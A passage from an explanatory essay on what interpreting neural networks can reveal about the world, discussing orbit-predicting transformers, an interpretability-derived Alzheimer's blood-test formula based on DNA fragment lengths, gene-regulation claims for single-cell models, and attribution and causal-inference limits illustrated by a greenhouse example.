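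In experiments on simple waves, the quality of this spatial map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Without a good map, a network can hardly compute the distance $r$, let alone $1/r^2$. However, the released transformer predicted positions extremely well, so its later layers must have represented location better than the probes on its tokens suggest.

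Continuous coordinates remove the problem, because the network then receives the position itself. Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that grow when the network feeds its own predictions back in as input, so that its predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise (a standard deviation of 0.1, on orbits 0.5 to 2 units in size), continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data they tried.

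When the resulting network was given the previous 100 positions as context, probes recovered the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the direction of its long axis almost perfectly, but recovered the force less well. Liu and colleagues concluded that the network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, as Kepler might have done, and so is still not Newtonian.

They then restricted the context to two positions, for a reason that comes from Newton's equation. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

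$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the pull of the Sun. No earlier position appears. Shortening the context reversed the probe results:

| Positions in context | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
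| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

At lengths in between, the network changed gradually from one description to the other.

This result is elegant, but the evidence for it comes only from probes. Liu and colleagues do not report deleting the force direction to see whether the predictions fail. Their planets also all orbited the same star, with $GM = 1$, whereas the stars in the data of Vafa and colleagues ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. A network can infer a planet's location and speed from two positions, but it would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the star pulls.

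Kepler's theory also fully described both transformers' training data, so nothing in the data favored Newton's. Both teams left out the planets' pull on each other, which made the simulated orbits perfect ellipses. Vafa and colleagues even generated theirs by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position along its ellipse at each moment. Other networks trained on simulated orbits also contain Kepler's regularities. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), the internal frequencies of a network trained without physical labels varied with the size $a$ of the orbit as $a^{-1.4991}$, close to the $a^{-1.5}$ of Kepler's third law.

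### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) propose that the original transformer had learned something about force and that the test erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of systems outside the training range, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network.

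They also found a plausible cause. The original training covered stars of many masses, but every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. During fine-tuning, the parts of the network that changed the most kept information about mass but lost information about speed and distance from the star.

This weakens the claim that the transformer had no representation of force, but it does not show that the transformer computes orbits from forces. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.83, and the ellipse-fitting network of Liu and colleagues scored about 0.9, so a network can evidently contain a fair approximation of the force while relying on something else. Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to their probe and got $1/r^2$ plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass. They call this an approximation. Someone who didn't already know the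 law would have had little reason to keep the first term and discard the second.

### Choosing a bias when the law is unknown

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) draw a general lesson from Vafa and colleagues' result. They observe that interpretability studies the model, not the world, and argue that nobody can extract an explanation that training never produced. They therefore recommend encouraging explanatory structure during training through pressure towards parsimony, which favours explaining many observations with few mechanisms, and compositionality, which favours mechanisms that can combine in new ways. They leave open whether larger models and more data would be enough on their own.

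The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* is less strict, arguing that simple, general biases are enough and that researchers "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". It agrees that a network cannot learn the law without such biases. Both sides want people to shape the training and differ mainly over how much. Internò and colleagues partly disagree with both, since they think ordinary training already takes a network part of the way to learning the law.

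There is a strong case for calling two of the three changes mild biases, because nearby points are similar in almost any physical system and almost any measurement contains noise. The third, the limit of two positions, is much more specific. Liu and colleagues chose it to match Newton's equation, which they knew involves acceleration. A system with hidden variables or a long memory would need a different limit.

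The networks with long contexts predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out noise. A researcher who kept the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have made a different choice and kept Kepler's theory. Probes also would not have revealed the force to someone who had no concept of it.

One option is to vary the limit and look for the shortest context that still predicts the next step well. On clean data, one position would do badly because it contains no information about speed, and two would do almost as well as a hundred. That would suggest a law about acceleration, even to someone who had never heard of Newton. With noisy measurements, each extra position helps a little, so the sharp improvement from one position to two is harder to see.

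A second option is to train on more varied systems. In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu points out that several world models can fit a single task equally well. Ellipses work for one planet but fail for chaotic motion, such as that of three bodies of similar mass, while Newton's law covers both. Researchers could therefore choose the bias that works best on systems unlike those in the training data. Real planets depart slightly from their ellipses, and in the 1840s astronomers used such departures in the orbit of Uranus to work out where to look for Neptune.

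Parsimony also depends on how varied the data are. For a single planet, an ellipse is about as short a description as a law of force. The law of force is shorter only when the data also include the Moon, comets and falling apples. Someone has to suspect that these all obey the same law before putting them into one training set.

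## An Alzheimer's blood test and other biological models

Researchers can compare a formula extracted from planetary orbits with Newton's law, but they have no such law for Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026 the companies Prima Mente and Goodfire, which makes tools for interpreting networks, reported that they had inspected a network Prima Mente had built to detect Alzheimer's from blood samples. The network seemed to rely mainly on the lengths of loose pieces of DNA, which nobody had studied systematically in that disease.

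### DNA fragments in the blood

Dying cells release their DNA into the blood in short pieces called cell-free DNA. Half of it disappears within about 15 to 30 minutes, so a sample mostly reflects cells that died recently. Some comes from brain cells, which is why a blood test might detect a brain disease.

The lengths of the pieces depend on how DNA is packed inside cells, where it winds around spools of protein. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026), about 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) wrap around each spool, and another protein stabilises about 20 more. The spools protect this DNA from the enzymes that cut it, so the most common length in blood is about 167 base pairs. Fragments from tumours tend to be shorter, and cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumours.

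Cell-free DNA also keeps its methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags that differs between cell types and helps control which genes are active. Researchers expected this to be the useful signal for Alzheimer's. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025), for example, compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found 102 positions in the DNA where methylation was associated with the disease.

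Prima Mente's network, Pleiades, reads both the letters and the tags. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) describes three versions, the largest with 7 billion weights, trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of the company's own data. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a second network on Pleiades's activations. The training data contained more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The company kept only fragments from regions where methylation differs between the relevant types of cell. The second network combines the activations for these fragments into a summary of each region, combines those summaries into one for the person, and uses that to predict the diagnosis.

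### From 7 billion weights to eleven measurements

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the companies' own account of the work, begins with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's methylation and length, but recovered where in the genome it came from less accurately. Methylation and length, the two candidate signals, were therefore both available to the disease classifier, though it might have used only one.

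To find out which, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used attribution to score how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate.

This is decent evidence that the classifier relied on length, but an intervention would have been stronger. A feature that tracks length can also contain other information, so deleting only the part that tracks length would show how much the classifier depends on length. Goodfire's undated customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, mentions that the team removed the dominant signals to look for weaker ones, but gives no results.

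The researchers also plotted Pleiades's activations for many fragments in three dimensions. The fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length, and the curve's bend changed at certain lengths, including 147 and 167. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers' report describes the bend at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. The plot still helped them choose which ranges of length to measure next.

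They then built a much simpler classifier that does not use Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of DNA, they computed seven measurements of fragment length, such as the median length or the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a spool. That gave 2,478 candidates for only 81 people, so many would have matched the diagnoses by luck. To reduce this risk, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the people and kept the 11 candidates chosen at least 90 times. Like the probe for grammatical number, the classifier uses logistic regression, which here converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability of Alzheimer's. This is a modest but explicit theory, since anyone with the weights and a sequenced blood sample could apply it.

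Goodfire calls this step distillation, but the researchers apparently fitted the formula to the patients' diagnoses, not to Pleiades's predictions. If so, the formula is not a simplified copy of the network. The researchers got the idea of what to measure from Pleiades, much as the knot network pointed to three of twelve invariants. Earlier work on cancer had also suggested looking at short fragments.

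### Results on 25 people

The researchers tested the formula on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and method of diagnosis. They measured performance by AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would give 0.5. For comparison, they built classifiers in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

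| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The fragment-length result is promising but very uncertain. An AUROC of 0.56 would make the test almost useless, while 0.95 would make it excellent. If the 25 people included 12 patients and 13 healthy people, there were only 156 patient-healthy pairs to compare, and moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08.

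The intervals for length and methylation also overlap, so the claim that length generalises better is still tentative. Because both classifiers scored the same people, testing the difference between them directly would be more informative than comparing their separate intervals. Adding the other measurements to length raised the score by 0.05 or 0.06, which could easily be due to chance in a group this small.

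The researchers also tried their final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease, another disorder in which brain cells die. It scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general. One would expect this result whether the formula had found something specific to Alzheimer's or a quirk of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected.

### Disease or sample handling

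Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict the diagnosis either because it tracks the disease or because it is correlated with something else about the data.

The concern is realistic because handling affects fragment length. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* (2018) compared seven DNA extraction kits and found that fragment sizes varied significantly between them. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in blood processed immediately than in archived samples, probably because white blood cells burst during storage and release longer DNA. Good practice can limit the effect. Three collection protocols, two of which used special tubes and allowed delays of up to 72 hours, gave no significant difference in 23 healthy volunteers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, list further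 influences, including freezing, transport and sequencing method.

If the healthy volunteers' blood in the Oxford study had waited longer for processing than the patients' blood, the volunteers' samples would contain additional long DNA, and the patients would appear to have more short fragments. The share of very short fragments is the most common type of measurement in Goodfire's formula. There is no evidence that this happened, but selecting measurements on 100 resamples would not have prevented the resulting bias, because a handling difference across the whole group appears in every resample.

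Two features of the study count against such an explanation. The researchers ranked the regions within each person instead of using raw lengths, so a change that lengthened fragments equally everywhere would have no effect, though DNA from burst white cells might still affect some regions more than others. The formula also worked, to some extent, on people from a different study. An artefact could explain this only if there were similar differences in how both studies handled patients and healthy people.

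A better experiment would recruit patients and healthy people of the same age at the same clinics, and confirm who has Alzheimer's with brain scans or spinal fluid. Staff who did not know the diagnoses would divide each person's blood into several tubes and process one immediately, another after a day and another after two days. If a person's score changed with the delay, the formula would be sensitive to handling. If patients' scores still differed from healthy people's in the tubes processed immediately, delay could not be the reason. *Pre‐analytical optimization of cell‐free DNA and extracellular vesicle‐derived DNA for mutation detection* (2026) used similar planned delays on 32 samples and found significantly more cell-free DNA after 24 hours, but its results concern the amount of DNA, not fragment length.

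Besides sample handling, patients' medicines or other illnesses may explain why their fragments differ, rather than Alzheimer's itself. It would help to follow people over several years and see whether their fragments change as the disease develops.

No larger test of the formula seems to have appeared yet. The customer story describes experimental validation as under way and a publication as forthcoming. The company CFDX is sponsoring a three-year UK study, SANDBOX, whose contact is one of the scientists behind Pleiades. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* describes a trial of blood tests, including epigenetic markers such as methylation, for patients referred to memory clinics. The trade publication GEN reports that 15 sites are using Pleiades in the study, but NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page lists its own site as still in setup, with a start date of September 2026. GEN also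 gives a company figure of 89% for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but this is for the full Pleiades model, not the eleven measurements.

An unrelated study, READ-OUT, may eventually help. It is due to enrol 3,165 people with cognitive impairment and measure how processing delays affect the accuracy of blood tests, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations. It will also analyse cell-free DNA, but it runs until October 2029.

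Doctors already have other blood tests for Alzheimer's, which measure proteins linked to the disease, such as pTau217. The FDA cleared the first in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). A test based on fragment length would have to add something to these, and comparing them on the same patients would show whether it does.

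### Which genes are active together and which control which

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on data from tens of millions of individual cells. Each cell is represented as a list of its genes with information about how active each one is, and the network learns to predict part of the list from the rest. Biologists would like to extract a map of gene regulation from these networks. Some genes make proteins called transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off, and biologists know only a fraction of these connections.

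A transformer's attention assigns a weight to each pair of genes, and the papers that introduced the two models promoted these weights as a way to infer regulatory maps. But two genes can be active together without either controlling the other, for example because a third gene controls both.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether attention reveals gene regulation, using data from an experiment in which biologists silenced 2,024 genes, one at a time, in more than 640,000 cells of a laboratory line. If it does, the genes that attention links to a silenced gene should be the ones whose activity changes. Across 280 silenced genes, Geneformer's attention predicted the changes with an AUROC of 0.704. The correlation between the genes' activity in untreated cells gave an AUROC of 0.703.

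A much simpler method, ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell without considering which gene had been silenced, did better than both, scoring 0.881. Some genes evidently respond to almost any disturbance. A model that used this variation and two other simple statistics about each gene scored 0.895, and adding attention changed the score by less than 0.001. In a line of retinal cells, attention clearly beat correlation, but it again added practically nothing to the simple statistics.

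Kendiukhov also disabled some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads. Disabling the 50 that best matched known regulatory connections lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Both effects are tiny, but they don't support the idea that a few heads contain the regulatory map.

Attention may still contain information about regulation. In Geneformer's later layers, it matched a database of known connections with an AUROC of up to 0.75. Kendiukhov attributes about 76% of this match to gene activity in one analysis but only about 3% in another, so its contribution is unclear. The test also had no positive control. Running a method already known to recover regulation from this kind of data would have shown whether the test could detect it. The finding that attention adds nothing useful to simple statistics is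 much more secure. Posner and colleagues cite separate work in which models of this kind did not outperform simpler baselines at predicting the effects of such experiments.

### Features with textbook names

Attention is only one part of a transformer, so the regulatory map might be elsewhere. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) looked for it in the activations of every layer. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to extract 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. To name a feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and compared them with databases of known biology. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry. One feature, for instance, was most active on genes that cells use when they divide.

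Some of these names also described what the features do. When Kendiukhov deleted 50 of Geneformer's features one at a time, deleting the median feature changed predictions for the genes in that feature's matching entry 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. The same test on scGPT showed no such difference, possibly because it had to use made-up activity levels.

The features did much worse on regulation. Silencing a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the changed features matched the genes that a transcription factor is known to control for only three of 48 factors. New autoencoders trained on a wider range of tissues raised this to five, none of which was among the original three, so the matches may well be due to chance. The test was not very sensitive, since silencing a gene changed only two or three features on average and the database of known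 connections is incomplete. Even so, the results give little reason to think that Geneformer has learned which genes control which. Kendiukhov suggests training such models on the results of silencing experiments, which provide causal evidence that data from ordinary cells do not.

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn from text. Posner and colleagues describe work on one of them, ESM-2, in which sparse autoencoders found features for binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and for recurring structural patterns. Nobody had labelled these in the training data, so the network had learned some biology from sequences alone, though biologists already had both concepts.

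Known concepts are also the easiest to find when researchers name features by looking them up in databases. Anything new would be among the features without a match, which make up nearly half of those in Geneformer. Kendiukhov found that over 95% of the unmatched features in four layers belonged to groups that also contained named ones, and took this as a sign that most are not random noise. The evidence is weak, as Kendiukhov concedes, because each layer has only six to twelve groups and they include almost every feature. Establishing that an unmatched feature represents an unknown process would require experiments on cells, such as silencing the genes that activate it most.

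## When a finding about a model is also a finding about the world

Goodfire analyzed Pleiades and found that the network's diagnoses of Alzheimer's depend mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments. This is a finding about the network. Showing that Alzheimer's changes those lengths in patients takes a further argument, which more inspection of the network cannot provide.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish two properties that people often treat as one. They call a model interpretable if people can follow how it turns inputs into outputs, and explainable if they can also connect its parts to knowledge of the subject. Under these definitions, Newton's law with a wildly wrong gravitational constant would be just as interpretable as the real law.

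Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly distinguish two reasons for studying a model. An auditor looks for faults and may care how the model handles inputs that never occur. A scientist wants to learn from the model, so only the properties that correspond to something in the world are useful. Many disputes about which interpretability method is correct come from mixing up these aims.

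### Three models of one greenhouse

Suppose a timer in a greenhouse switches a lamp and a heater on and off together, so the hours of light $L$ and the hours of heat $H$ are equal every day. The plants grow one millimetre for each hour of light, and heat has no effect. Three researchers train models on the greenhouse's records and get

$$f_{\text{light}} = L, \qquad f_{\text{heat}} = H, \qquad f_{\text{average}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(L + H)$$

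All three models predict growth perfectly, on old records and on new ones from the same greenhouse. But each implies a different theory of what makes plants grow, and two of these theories are wrong.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two kinds of feature attribution that give different results in such cases. Both use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. If $v(S)$ is the output to expect when only the inputs in $S$ are known, the share that goes to light is

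$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(L) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(L,H) - v(H)\big]$$

This is the average of what light adds when it comes first and what it adds when heat is already known.

The two kinds of attribution differ in how they treat the unknown input. The "interventional" kind, which is faithful to the model, lets it vary over its usual range as if the timer did not exist. The "observational" kind, which is faithful to the data, uses whatever the known input reveals about it, so knowing that the lamp was on for 12 hours means knowing the same about the heater. If the timer runs for 8 hours on an average day, each model predicts 4 mm more than usual on a 12-hour day. The attributions divide those 4 mm as follows:

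| Model | Faithful to the model | Faithful to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Light only | light 4, heat 0 | light 2, heat 2 |
| Heat only | light 0, heat 4 | light 2, heat 2 |
| Average | light 2, heat 2 | light 2, heat 2 |

The middle column describes each model correctly but would leave the three researchers with three different theories. The right-hand column would lead them to agree, but only that light and heat are equally informative about growth. This is true as long as the timer connects the two, but it doesn't show that the plants need only the light. The correct division, 4 and 0, appears once in the table, and the light model's accuracy gives no reason to choose it over the others.

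Each kind of attribution has a drawback. Interventional attribution runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as 12 hours of light with 3 of heat. Observational attribution can credit an input that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with health records of 25,535 people and a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't in the model, but it received credit because it correlates with inputs that were. Such credit can be useful, for example for checking whether a model indirectly relies on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

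"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right choice between the two depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the attribution should be faithful to the bank's model. In a test on real loan data, the researchers replaced applicants' inputs with average values, starting with the inputs ranked most important. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking was faithful to the model.

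"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends explanations that are faithful to the data for biological discovery. Its test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them, so the correct answer was known. The model was a lasso, which tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. The data-faithful ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the model-faithful one, because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. This helps in deciding which genes to study next, but a gene can still rank highly just because it is usually active alongside one that matters.

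### Associations and causes

In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a straight-line model fitted to records from Portuguese schools, in which a student's expected mathematics grade rises by 0.77 points for each extra point in Portuguese. A neural network that used all the available information about the students reduced the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights has a comparable meaning. They consider it hopeless to look for meaning in single elements of such networks. One unit in an image network, for instance, responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. (Sparse autoencoders, which became popular later, are an attempt to solve this problem.)

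Their alternative is to treat the whole network as an estimate of something in the world. If training minimises squared error, the best possible predictor is $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome $Y$ among all cases with inputs $x$. Some scientific questions have answers that follow from $m$. The expected mathematics grade of students with Portuguese grade $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P = p] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(X) \mid P = p\big]$$

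so a researcher can estimate it by averaging the network's predictions over students who have that grade. In the school data, the two grades rise together between about 8 and 17 on the 20-point scale. Outside that range there are too few students to tell.

The estimate can be wrong because the network is not the best possible predictor or because the sample is small. Freiesleben and colleagues show how to compute confidence intervals that include both errors, but the intervals rest on the untestable assumption that the training method is right on average. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) finds that the errors in two common measures of importance depend on how much worse the model predicts than the best possible one. Accuracy therefore matters a great deal, but it isn't enough, since all three greenhouse models are perfectly accurate.

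*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) warns that the popular method of shuffling one input's values and measuring how much worse the predictions get requires independent inputs, which real data seldom have. To find out whether an input adds information that the others lack, it recommends, among other methods, retraining the model without that input. In the greenhouse, a model retrained without either heat or light still predicts perfectly, so both inputs score zero. The scores are correct, because neither input adds information to the other, but someone who read them as causal importance would wrongly conclude that the plants need neither heat nor light.

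All of these methods describe associations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: what goes together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had been different. The finding that students who are good at Portuguese tend to be good at mathematics answers a question at the lowest level. An ordinary predictive model can't tell us whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve their mathematics without further assumptions, because that question is at the middle level.

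Intervening on a network's internals does not change this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers who say a component controls some behaviour are making a claim about causal influence within the model. Deleting the heat input from the heat-only model would ruin its predictions, even though unplugging the heater would not affect the plants.

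Freiesleben and colleagues list some exceptions. A causal reading of the model carries over to the world if the inputs are causally independent of each other and all of them affect the outcome. It can also carry over if researchers know enough about the causes to adjust for every confounding factor, or if the training data include interventions. The greenhouse records meet none of these conditions. Even a botanist who knew every possible cause of growth could not adjust for heat, because whenever the plants got light, they also got an equal amount of heat.

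### Opaque networks and weak links

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, limits how much people can understand about the world from networks. Many philosophers have instead thought that people learn little about the world from networks because nobody understands how the networks work.

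The argument starts from a model whose workings are fully known. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board soon became segregated. This shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any real city. Researchers found limited evidence for that only years later, by studying the preferences of real people. Knowing more about the program, such as the path of each coin, would not have provided that evidence.

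Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One detects skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so its link to disease is weaker.

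The remaining network uses dating-site photographs to classify people as gay or straight. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it scored the gay man as more likely to be gay 91% of the time. Its creators took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, so its accuracy gives little support to the theory.

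The fragment-length finding fits Sullivan's account well, since the main doubt is whether the lengths reflect the disease or how the samples were handled. It also shows why opacity still matters. The researchers expected methylation to be the main signal until they looked inside Pleiades, so without looking they would probably have gathered evidence for the wrong link. Sullivan partly allows for this, accepting that people need a general idea of what a network responds to.

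In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) replies that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain. Jensen sees them as phenomenological models, which describe patterns in data without giving the causes. On this view, the patterns are already grounded in evidence, and the uncertainty is about the mechanism that produces them. The transformers that predict orbits support Jensen's view. Their predictions match the simulated planets, but accurate predictions don't explain what holds a planet in its orbit. In the Alzheimer's study, however, the mechanism is uncertain, and so is whether the pattern holds outside two small groups of people.

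### Suggestions that someone else can justify

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) relies on an old distinction between how scientists come up with a claim and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody needs to examine the dream if the experiment works. The same goes for an opaque network that only suggests where to look, as with the knot theorem.

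In Duede's other case, the best theory of where earthquake aftershocks occur had an AUC of 0.583, barely better than guessing, while a network trained on past earthquakes reached 0.85. The seismologists compared the network's maps of likely aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities they had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. None of the three was an input or output of the network, and nobody knows whether the network represents them internally. Duede holds that this doesn't matter, because the new theory is consistent with physical principles and predicts better than the old one.

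That is reasonable, but the justification is less independent of the network than a proof would be. The three quantities described the network well, so they would also reproduce any mistakes it had learned from the earthquake records. To justify the theory independently, seismologists would have to test it on earthquakes that weren't used to train the network or choose the quantities.

Duede allows that opacity can be a problem when a network's output is itself the conclusion, as in a medical diagnosis, because people then have to justify the output without being able to examine the reasons for it. Poor suggestions can also waste time, since laboratory tests of thousands of supposed connections between genes, such as those from Geneformer's attention weights, would be slow.

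### Whether there is an explanation to extract

Posner and colleagues doubt that ordinary training produces an explanation inside a network, so they want to change the training. They regard a good explanation as a small set of reusable mechanisms that accounts for many observations. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions. Many ways of organising a network predict equally well, but few keep the mechanisms separate, and training does not favour those few.

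A mathematical result supports the premise that many solutions can be equally good. Without a suitable inductive bias, no method can reliably recover the separate factors behind a set of observations, because infinitely many representations fit the observations equally well. A correct prediction also need not be an explanation. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the height explains the shadow.

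Posner and colleagues propose systems called mechanistic world models, which would learn a library of mechanisms and combine them differently for each situation. Training would minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \Omega_p + \Omega_c$$

where $\Omega_p$ penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, and $\Omega_c$ encourages the system to reuse mechanisms across situations. They acknowledge that no existing system does all of this.

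The orbit models are their best evidence, since the original transformer predicted positions almost perfectly but failed to apply the law of gravity. But networks trained on modular addition did learn a compact method that people could largely recover. Weight decay put mild pressure on them towards simplicity, but nobody designed them around reusable mechanisms. The knot network also led to a theorem, although people found only a hint in it about which inputs mattered, not an explanation. The argument is a convincing warning that an explanation may be missing, but it doesn't establish that ordinary training never produces one, or that a network without one is useless to science.

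A preference for simplicity would not settle the greenhouse question either. It would rule out the average model, which uses two inputs where one is enough, but it would not help us choose between light and heat. A preference for mechanisms that work in many situations would help only if the data included a greenhouse with separate timers for light and heat.

### Evidence from outside the model

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world. The mechanism is useful because it can be precise enough to yield predictions that researchers can test without the model, using methods that depend on the subject.

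Proof is the strongest check because it covers every case, including those absent from the training data. It also has the narrowest use because it works only for mathematical claims, as King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. For example, a physicist can prove that an inverse-square force produces elliptical orbits but needs observations to show that the Sun exerts such a force.

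An experiment can separate causes that always occur together in the records. In the greenhouse, someone could run the lamp for 12 hours with the heater off. The light model predicts 12 mm of growth, the average model 6 mm and the heat model none, so one day's measurement would rule out two of them. King describes a robot called Adam that automated this kind of reasoning in the 2000s. It stored rival hypotheses about yeast genes, selected and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each.

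An experiment can mislead if the rest of the system reacts to it. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly switching off one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, while birds with permanent damage there recover their song. Someone who had only switched the region off suddenly might have concluded that the birds can't sing without it. Some experiments are also impossible, since nobody can change the mass of the Sun or give people Alzheimer's.

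Data from a different source can show that a pattern was an accident of the original data. Sullivan mentions an image classifier that told dogs from wolves by the snow in the background. Photographs of wolves taken in summer would have revealed the problem, but another collection of winter photographs would not, however large it was. A second dataset helps only to the extent that it lacks the quirks of the first, and this limit also applies to the second group of people in the Alzheimer's study.

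Checking a model against a different kind of measurement can be more informative than checking it against more of the same kind. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) discusses a network trained on recordings of brain cell activity. The network's weights were partly consistent with the cells' types, shapes and connections. A quirk of the recordings would be unlikely to produce such a match, but the match doesn't show that the network computes as the brain does.

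**Agreement across models** shows that a finding isn't an accident of one training run, such as a single AlphaZero network's preference for one reply in the Ruy Lopez. Researchers have to decide what should agree across models. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm in a language model can stay fairly constant while the components that implement it change, and that separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different features within the same overall region of a network's activations. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that training milestones came at consistent times across runs of the same language model, and at only slightly different times in different models.

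But models trained on the same data can agree on something false. Suppose a thousand researchers each use the greenhouse records to predict plant growth from a weighted sum of light and heat, starting from small random weights. Because the two inputs are always equal, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so each model ends up close to the average of light and heat. All thousand researchers would conclude that the heater matters about as much as the lamp. A different kind of model might break this agreement. A lasso, for example, would probably put all the weight on one input and predict equally well. The researchers would then know that they can't work out from these records which input makes the plants grow.

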